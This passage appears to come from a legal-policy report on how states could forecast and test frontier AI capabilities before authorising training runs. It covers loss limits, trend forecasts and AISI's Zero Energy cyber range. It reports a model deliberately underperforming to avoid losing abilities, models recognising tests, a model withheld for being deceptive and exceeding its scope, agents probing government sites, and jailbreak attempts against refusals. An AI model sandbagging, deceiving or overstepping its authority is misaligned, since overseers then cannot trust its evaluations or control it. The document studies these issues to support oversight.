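| 99% | 82% |

A tester who counted only complete break-ins would see almost none until the model was close to being dangerous. The tester could have forecast the change by measuring the individual steps, but only if they had guessed correctly which steps an attack would need.

### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using loss to decide when developers should hold back. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing loss, and published figures for OpenAI's own models. 机器之心 reports a log-perplexity of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

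Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each limit until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's prediction of "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki says he does not know what these capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects that in that range, current methods of checking a model's behaviour will work less well and models will recognize tests more often.

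Pachocki has good reasons for choosing loss. According to 机器之心, it sums up broad ability in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and they can predict it before the run starts, which would also help a state applying the Prevention Articles.

The forecast of when a model will reach that range depends on which past trend a forecaster extends. Cotra and Denain, of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the faster rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months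 and to 0.68 in four. At the slower rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 would take more than two years.

The faster rate may not last. In a LessWrong thread, *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, part of the fall was a one-time catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of held-out data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for that.

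Even if the date were certain, Pachocki's forecast would be little help in deciding what to prepare for. Nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, complained in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase. Pachocki reasonably expects important new abilities because earlier falls in loss brought them, but a regulator could not use that reasoning to choose between preparing for better hacking and for better virus design.

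### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's training compute and its models' losses in an article replying to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning.

His comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. The table lists the losses and AECI scores that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts alongside the public ECI scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Claude 3.6 is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

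| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores about 20 points higher. The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their AECI scores span more than ten points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is considerably more capable. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but Epoch AI's independent scores show the same pattern. Epoch's margins of error for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap.

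In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with published weights, the ECI score of models with the same loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight score, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. A regulator who used last year's models to infer ability from a forecast loss would therefore underestimate it, and the error would grow each year. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, whose developers can spend far more on post-training.

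Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how they adjust the weights near the end of pretraining, without weakening the finished product. Customers do not pay for a low loss, but they do notice when a model does badly at their work, so a company would lose money by deliberately lowering its ECI score.

He also fears that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic ran automated checks for misaligned behaviour on four models post-trained at the same time. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored worst (3.19), and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored best (2.67). Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize a test.

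Pachocki and Kaplan disagree more about limits than about forecasting. Pachocki acknowledges that loss does not capture advances made outside pretraining, and Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning, alongside tests of the finished model and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A state trying to forecast a model's capabilities should therefore ask about the planned post-training as well as the predicted loss.

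### Comparing losses between companies

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have nearly the same AECI scores, 179.4 and 176.4. Their losses, 0.237 and 0.761, differ mostly because the two companies measure loss differently.

One difference is token size. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of the negative log probabilities) of 1,300. If the first model's developer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, the average loss is 1.0 per token. If the second model's developer splits it into 2,000, the average is only 0.65. A common limit on average loss that ignored token size would stop the second model first.

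Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. The companies would also need to use the same test text, because some text is easier to predict, and OpenAI's figures were measured on its private code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could produce a shared dataset fairly easily. A State of origin could also keep its own collection of unpublished text and have every developer test its pretrained models on it. The State could then judge each new forecast against comparable past results.

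Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, think a limit on loss would do some good but that other ways of slowing AI would do more. They illustrate how a developer could cheat by imagining a capable model that can never produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick immediately, but developers could find subtler ones, and some changes to training methods made for legitimate reasons would also distort the loss.

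Larsen and colleagues also think that existing pretrained models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Under a limit, developers would keep discovering better pretraining methods they were not allowed to use. If the limit ended, or if someone stole the methods, a company could use them all at once. A forecaster relying on the slow trend under the limit would badly underestimate the next model's capabilities.

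### Forecasts from past trends

Forecasters can extrapolate from past test results instead of using the loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), by the British AI testing organization Apollo Research, is one of the more careful attempts. Apollo backtested six methods on 38 models, checking how well each method would have predicted results that were already known.

Apollo based its main forecasts on the date. It fitted a straight line to the ratings over time of leading models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers, and extended the line to a future date. It then used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a test score, since a score cannot go above 100 per cent. The method needs no private information, so a State likely to be affected could use it without the developer's help. But it predicts the score of the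 best model available on a certain date, while a State has to decide about a particular run.

In February 2025, Apollo forecast that in January 2026 well-equipped models would solve 87 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 66 per cent of those in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The software forecast was slightly too high. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and its rivals' best models scored about the same. The hacking forecast was probably too low, since Anthropic had already reported 76.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, though with ten attempts at each task.

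Errors of about ten points are respectable for a forecast made nearly a year ahead. But Apollo Research was much less certain about when models would reach particular levels. It expected models to score 90 per cent on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from April 2026 to April 2029. It expected expert performance on a test of AI research skills in the same month, but with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A range of nearly eight years would be of little use to an official deciding on a run that is about to start.

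Another well-known trend is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human professional would take, that a model can complete half the time. METR first found that it doubled about every seven months. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, four leading models of 2025 reached their predicted time horizons one to three months early. The last of them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon of more than two hours. METR later estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models. In a year, a two-hour time horizon would grow to between six and seven hours at the older rate and to more than 21 hours at the newer one.

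To extend a trend, a forecaster also needs good measurements of today's models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### When the trend breaks

Most large errors in trend forecasts come from changes in the trend. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the models that followed.

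The break came at different times for different developers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) looks at the companies separately and finds that OpenAI sped up in 2024 but Anthropic did so only in late 2025, each roughly doubling its pace. A state that used the industry's overall trend to forecast an Anthropic run in 2025 would have been relying on a trend that fit OpenAI better.

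People disagree about why Anthropic's models began improving faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an investigation by METR, which found that the models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a margin of error from 1.3 to three times as fast. METR thought that AI systems doing AI research probably explained most of the change. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't be the same gain from reasoning training that OpenAI had already made, arriving later at Anthropic. The pace may keep increasing as the models get better at research if METR is right, but it may settle at a new steady rate if nostalgebraist is.

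Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, makes the data still harder to interpret. It belonged to a new family of models larger than the company's Opus models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's AECI scores and suggests that the scores jumped with Mythos and then rose about 1.6 times as steeply as before. In dprkay's view, METR's evidence rules out a jump alone but is consistent with a jump followed by a steeper slope.

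An outside forecaster who extrapolated from the Opus models in March 2026 would probably have underestimated Mythos. Anthropic was in a better position to forecast because it knew it was training a larger kind of model and could compare its trial results with those from earlier runs. Some sudden jumps in capability would therefore surprise the public but not the developer, and a state that could have asked the developer about them could hardly call them unforeseeable.

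### From a test score to a foreign hospital

Apollo, Epoch AI and METR all forecast performance on tests, but a dangerous ability is harder to forecast than a test score. Cybench consists of contest puzzles with known solutions, while an attacker targeting a real hospital would face unfamiliar equipment and perhaps someone watching the network. A high score suggests a model could help an attacker, but it does not show how much. For some dangers, such as designing a more harmful virus, there may be no public series of scores from which to extrapolate.

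Harm is harder still to forecast, because it also depends on who gets access to the model and how well the victims defend themselves. Take a planned hacking model with published weights. Suppose that forecasters give it an 80 per cent chance of reaching a certain score. If it does, experts think there is a 50 per cent chance that it can break into hospital networks, and if it can, a 20 per cent chance that someone uses it to close a foreign hospital within two years. The probability of harm by this route is

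0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 per cent

The forecasters could check the first figure against their past record, but the other two are closer to guesses. If reasonable experts put the second between 10 and 80 per cent and the third between 5 and 50, the result could range from 0.4 to 32 per cent. The highest estimate would still be 80 times the lowest even if the test score were forecast perfectly.

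A forecast can make a risk foreseeable, even though it cannot supply the probability of harm that the legal definition of risk seems to require. If a developer's trial runs suggest that its next model will be much better at breaking into networks than models that criminals have already used, a properly informed observer would expect more serious attacks. The State of origin could hardly claim later that it had no plausible indication of harm, even if nobody could have estimated the probability.

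Pachocki's forecast is weaker evidence on its own, because he names no ability and so gives no plausible account of how harm would occur. His warning that checks on a model's behaviour will become less reliable is more specific. A state that learned of a planned run in that range would have good reason to ask what the developer would do if its usual checks failed.

The lack of a probability of harm matters least when a state can reason from past misuse. For example, a forecast might show that a new model will be as capable as one that people have already misused, and the developer might plan similarly weak safeguards. For a disaster that has never happened, an exact probability is mostly the forecaster's personal judgement, though a state could still act on a well-supported range.

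A state could improve forecasts of a model's loss and test scores by requiring developers to file them before each run and then comparing them with the results. Each forecast would include a range that the developer expects to contain the result nine times out of ten. If developers filed 50 forecasts, about 45 of the results should fall within their ranges. If only 30 did, the regulator would know that developers were too confident and could widen the ranges in future applications.

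The regulator should be more suspicious of a forecast that a model will be weak than of one that it will be strong. A developer that predicts a weak model may avoid months of assessment, and it can later do more reinforcement learning than it included in the forecast. A state that accepted forecast test scores as evidence, as the EU does, could accept them only for the post-training described in the application. A developer that later wanted to do more post-training would then have to submit a new forecast.

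## What can tests of a trained model establish?

Testers can observe what a trained model does instead of predicting it. They can show fairly conclusively that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that it lacks one. A state could not tell even from a perfect measurement of the model whether anyone abroad is likely to come to harm.

### How testers build an evaluation

A capability evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might use the model and what harm they might do. For example, a criminal group might force foreign hospitals to close by breaking into their networks. Testers divide the scenario into steps, such as getting into the network, taking control of more machines and shutting down the systems that doctors need. They then give the model tasks that represent those steps, using their own practice systems.

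The model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its full ability. They give it software tools, try different instructions and allow several attempts. They often use a version without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. They then compare the score with a level that they or the developer chose beforehand. A developer that chose the level afterwards would be tempted to set it just above the score, because it would have a finished model ready to earn money.

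Automated tasks are the cheapest tests to run, because a program can check the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses hacking puzzles at four levels of difficulty. In each puzzle, the model has to find hidden text that it can reach only by exploiting a weakness. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. AISI later found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time.

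In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model as an attacker would and adapt to its responses. They can find problems that no fixed set of tasks covers, but two teams may get different results, and neither can easily repeat the other's work. Developers now automate some of this work. OpenAI, for example, used AI attackers to look for ways around the refusals of its GPT-6 Astra model.

Researchers measure how much a model helps a person by running an uplift study, in which some novices use the model and others have only the internet. In Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude Opus 4, novices had to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent.

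AI models may find it harder to help with laboratory work than with planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on harmless laboratory tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit, and today's models are much stronger. Such trials are also slow, so a developer may have released a newer model by the time the results appear.

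### The levels that companies use

The leading developers' safety policies set levels of dangerous ability and describe how each developer will respond when a model reaches one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two levels, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The table gives examples from each policy, including OpenAI's definition of Critical for cybersecurity.

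| Company | Example of a level | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Given only a general goal, the model devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon | Stronger security for the weights, and measures to block such requests |
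| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with major cyberattacks to add severe harm | Stronger security for the weights, and a review of the safeguards before release |

When a model reaches a level, the developer usually has to add protections rather than abandon the model. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and the company released it with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy once required the company to pause if it couldn't provide the protections in time, but the 2026 version dropped that unilateral promise.

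A state could not adopt these levels unchanged for the Prevention Articles. OpenAI designed its framework for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Closing one foreign hospital for several days would be significant harm in the legal sense but would fall far short of that definition. A model below all the companies' levels may therefore still carry a high probability of significant harm.

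### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published one of the clearest demonstrations so far that a model has a dangerous ability. It used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to take over. Testers had planted a weak route in AISI's earlier ranges. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

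Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. The testers told it to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems and gave it no other guidance.

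AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An equipment fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating.

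Twelve runs are not many, but twelve successes are hard to explain as luck. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of solving all twelve:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The result's implications for a real company are less clear. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Nobody was monitoring the network, whereas a real company's security staff might notice an intruder during the 15 hours a typical run took. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.

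A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, which made the task even easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the models in effect began with a foothold inside the network. Attackers often get a foothold with a stolen password, so the result is still relevant to real attacks. But it is better evidence that the models can take over a well-defended network from inside than that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

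The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways to break in but also less to search. They also had no internet access, which could have hindered them. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

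### When a model fails a test

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the Astra models' successes. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A model that fails every test run may still succeed occasionally in real use. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of breaking into each network. It would have a 28 per cent chance of failing all 12 runs of a test (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), but a criminal who used it against 50 similar networks could expect to get into five.

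The token limit alone can change the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had applied the 50-million-token limit it uses for its harder puzzles, at least half of the runs would have ended before the model succeeded.

People can also give a model better tools after the test. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, ranked models by the threat they posed. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that inexpensive extra software removed the differences between them. A state that had approved a model because of its low rank would have had to reconsider the approval.

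Booz Allen also found that all nine frontier models it tested scored zero against a real, previously unknown flaw in a large piece of software. But Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra has found exploitable unknown flaws in browser and operating system software without human help. A regulator would therefore have been wrong to treat the zero scores as a firm limit on what AI could do.

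Evaluators accept that they cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, and they try to leave a margin for error. Google DeepMind sets warning scores below its actual capability levels to give itself time to prepare. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI later did much the same with GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, under the river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, the fuller procedure began if the joint body could not decide.

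Anthropic also enters Claude in hacking competitions, partly to check how well its staff can elicit the model's abilities. It says a contest lasting a few days leaves no time to improve the model, so the staff have to get the most out of it as it is.

A model's failure on a test is more reassuring when the task was easy. A model that cannot solve a beginner's puzzle, even with good tools and many attempts, is very unlikely to carry out a whole attack. A state could use simple tests to clear many of the harmless models that a low compute threshold would flag, and reserve expensive tests for the models that pass the simple ones.

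### When the tests become too easy

A test also becomes less useful once every new model passes it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The first score would have suggested that the model could exploit almost any flaw, and left no room to measure the next model's improvement.

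Replacing a test that models have solved takes time. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range with a planted route. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but cannot say by how much, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress from the two results.

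When models solve the same test, evaluators can still compare their time and cost. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer one cost 61 per cent less. Some tests also have hard tasks left. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that used real systems and were grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A later model could still improve on GPT-6 Astra's result by solving some of the remaining 140.

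If existing models already score 100 per cent on a test, a state cannot use it to find out what a new training run would add to existing dangers.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. In 2024, Apollo Research showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do the latter. Its accuracy on arithmetic questions fell from 99 per cent to 34 per cent when it was also given a document warning that a high score would lead the developer to remove some of the model's abilities.

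A model that recognises a test can hide an ability, but it cannot fake a successful break-in. Test recognition therefore casts little doubt on the Zero Energy successes, though it could help to explain a surprising failure. It is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it expects a check will pass them.

Evaluators can sometimes recover an ability that a model hides. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the instructions included a password. Further training on a few good answers often brought the ability back without the password. To use this method, evaluators need permission to retrain the model and good answers to train it on, which may not exist for a task that no person can do.

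Developers can also make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, covers simulations based on the company's internal coding work. It also has a section on metagaming, meaning a model's reasoning about how its testers or trainers will judge it. But as Kaplan's comparison showed, the model with the best behaviour score may also be the most likely to recognize the test.

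### Behaviour and safeguards

The harm a model does also depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when nobody has told it exactly how to behave. Tests of ability alone don't measure propensity. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, but Gooding reports that Astra still went beyond that scope in independent tests.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because the model behaved poorly in tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its task without asking. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations,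 one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting what it had done. The obstacle was the model's conduct rather than its ability; OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra despite that model's Critical rating for cybersecurity.

OpenAI withheld the model from the public because of the tests, but it had already trained the model. By then, a thief could have stolen the weights, or the model could have misbehaved inside the company. (OpenAI separately paused training in September 2026 after incidents involving its agents, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.) In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approved of the decision to scrap the model but objected that a private company had made it. The Prevention Articles would give such decisions to the State of origin, but a State that relied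 on tests of the finished model would learn of the problem too late to refuse the training run.

Testers can also measure how well safeguards work. In a set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If 20 attempts each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83 per cent.

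OpenAI says it supplements refusals by monitoring accounts and applying stricter limits to those it considers risky, so someone who made 20 attempts might well attract attention. Monitoring does not help if a thief runs a stolen copy of the model elsewhere. Refusals also vary with the setting. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it lacked login details, while a related model built for cybersecurity carried out the same task.

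### From an ability to harm abroad

Suppose tests prove that a model can take over hospital networks. To judge the risk of significant harm abroad, a state still has to estimate how many people will have access to the model without effective safeguards, how many of them intend to attack, how many attacks each person can make, and how well foreign hospitals can defend themselves.

An invented example shows how much these estimates matter. Say that 200 people get unrestricted access and one in ten of them attacks foreign hospitals. Each attacker tries 50 hospitals, and one attempt in 500 closes a hospital for several days. The expected number of closures is

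200 × 1/10 × 50 × 1/500 = 2

If better safeguards reduced unrestricted access to ten people, the expected number of closures would fall to 0.1, and the chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent. The model's ability would not have changed. A cyber range provides some evidence about the 1 in 500 figure, but none about the others. Even that evidence is limited, because Zero Energy had no security staff and a hospital might have some.

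The evidence about scale is perhaps the most worrying. At $168 each, 1,000 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $168,000, which a successful criminal group could afford. Real networks might cost more or less to attack, but an attacker would no longer need a skilled person for each one. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to let hostile actors work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but not to change their goals fundamentally.

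Defenders can use the same abilities. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. But the NCSC official Dave Chismon, quoted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), said attackers may benefit sooner because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. The September 2026 article also noted that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

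By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency warned that AI was making attackers faster, more persistent and able to work on a larger scale at lower cost, largely because they can combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, not doing the kind of original research that AISI saw in the Astra models. A state that looked only at the highest test scores might have focused on the wrong models, because a weaker model that criminals can easily get may do more harm than a stronger one behind good safeguards.

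Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly take this as support for their view that harm depends mainly on access and defences. Evaluators do not claim that an ability amounts to a harm. AISI says that its results do not reflect public use, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes both ability tests and threat modelling, which examines how people might misuse the model. Test results still matter in law, because a test can make a harm foreseeable, as a forecast can, but on firmer evidence.

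A State of origin can ask the developer about access and safeguards, and its own police and intelligence services about intent. It usually knows much less about how well hospitals in another country are defended, and may have to ask that country.

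## At what stage of development must the state decide?

The Prevention Articles require authorization before a hazardous activity starts, but the best evidence about an AI model comes from tests after training. A state can decide more than once, but a later assessment cannot make up for a missing earlier one, as Costa Rica found with the late studies of its road.

### How the Articles allow for later decisions

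The Articles cover planned activities as well as those under way, so the state's duties can begin while a training run is still being planned and continue after it starts. The International Law Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. A training run could likewise become a covered activity partway through, for example if researchers published a cheap method for turning models of that kind into hacking tools in the run's fifth week. The state would then have to treat the remaining weeks as a covered activity, even though it was correct to treat the run as safe at first.

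Under article 6(1)(b), the developer also needs new authorization for a major change to a covered activity if the change may increase the risk or alter its nature or scope. The Commission's examples include adding production capacity, introducing new technology on a large scale and moving an airport runway. Doubling the compute of an authorized frontier run would probably qualify. Article 6(1)(c) requires authorization for a change that would turn a harmless activity into a covered one. The developer of the small translation model in the earlier table needed no authorization, but would need it before training the model on examples of computer break-ins.

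If a developer breaks the terms of its authorization, article 6(3) requires the state to act and, where necessary, withdraw the authorization. The state must also apply a new authorization system to activities already under way. The Commission allows operators a suitable period to comply, and the state can choose whether they must stop work in the meantime.

The waiting period for other states' replies is poorly suited to this system. If a state made five decisions about one model and waited six months each time, it would wait two and a half years in total, and the model would be obsolete by then. The delay could be shorter, because six months is a maximum and the State of origin could describe all the planned stages in its first notice. The Commission expects that state to pass on data that become available later. On this reading, it would have to give a new notice only if the developer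 changed the plan substantially or the results showed a greater risk than the first notice described. Another state could object that article 6 treats every major change as a new decision, so each one should start a new waiting period.

### Five decision points

A state could use five points in development, each with different evidence and different options.

| Point | Evidence available | Options still open |
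|---|---|---|
| The plan | Compute, data, security, earlier models, forecasts | Refuse the run, or change its size, data or security |
| A checkpoint partway through pretraining | Loss so far, and rough tests of a saved copy | Pause or stop the run, or tighten security |
| Start of a large post-training run | Tests of the pretrained model, small trial runs, planned tasks and tools | Refuse this training, change the tasks, or isolate the model |
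| First internal use | Tests of the trained model, and records of its conduct in training | Limit its access and tasks, monitor it, or shut it down |
| Release | Fuller tests, tests of safeguards, and experience of internal use | Refuse or delay release, or allow only hosted access |

The state can change the most about a training run at the planning stage, although it also knows the least about the run then. It can require the developer to remove virus genomes from the training data, which is much easier than trying to remove what a finished model has learned from them. It can also require strong protection against theft to be in place before the weights exist, and specify when the developer must seek further permission.

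A checkpoint is a saved copy of the unfinished model. While the main run continues, the developer can briefly post-train the copy to follow instructions and then test it. Testing therefore causes little delay unless the results are worrying.

A copy of the model saved halfway through training can be quite informative about the finished pretrained model. By the formula from Hoffmann's team, the 400-billion-parameter model would have a loss of about 1.838 after half of its 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.820 at the end. The difference is smaller than the gain from a fourfold increase in compute. A real halfway copy would have a somewhat higher loss than 1.838, because it would miss the smaller weight adjustments that developers usually make near the end of a run, which lower the loss further.

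Dangerous abilities could still increase quickly in the second half of the run, as in the earlier example of the 20-step attack, so testers should score each step as well as complete attacks. The permit should also state in advance which results would pause the run, since the developer will be reluctant to stop once it has spent half its budget.

A large post-training run needs its own decision because the model learns by acting at this stage. It may run code, use a browser and work on a task for hours, so it can do harm during training. The state should ask what the model will have access to, who will monitor it and how quickly they can stop it.

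OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that a developer can pause to gather evidence at this point. In August, the company had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It had also begun to monitor all reinforcement learning that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the monitoring indicates a serious breach and they cannot rule one out within 30 minutes. A state could write similar conditions into a permit.

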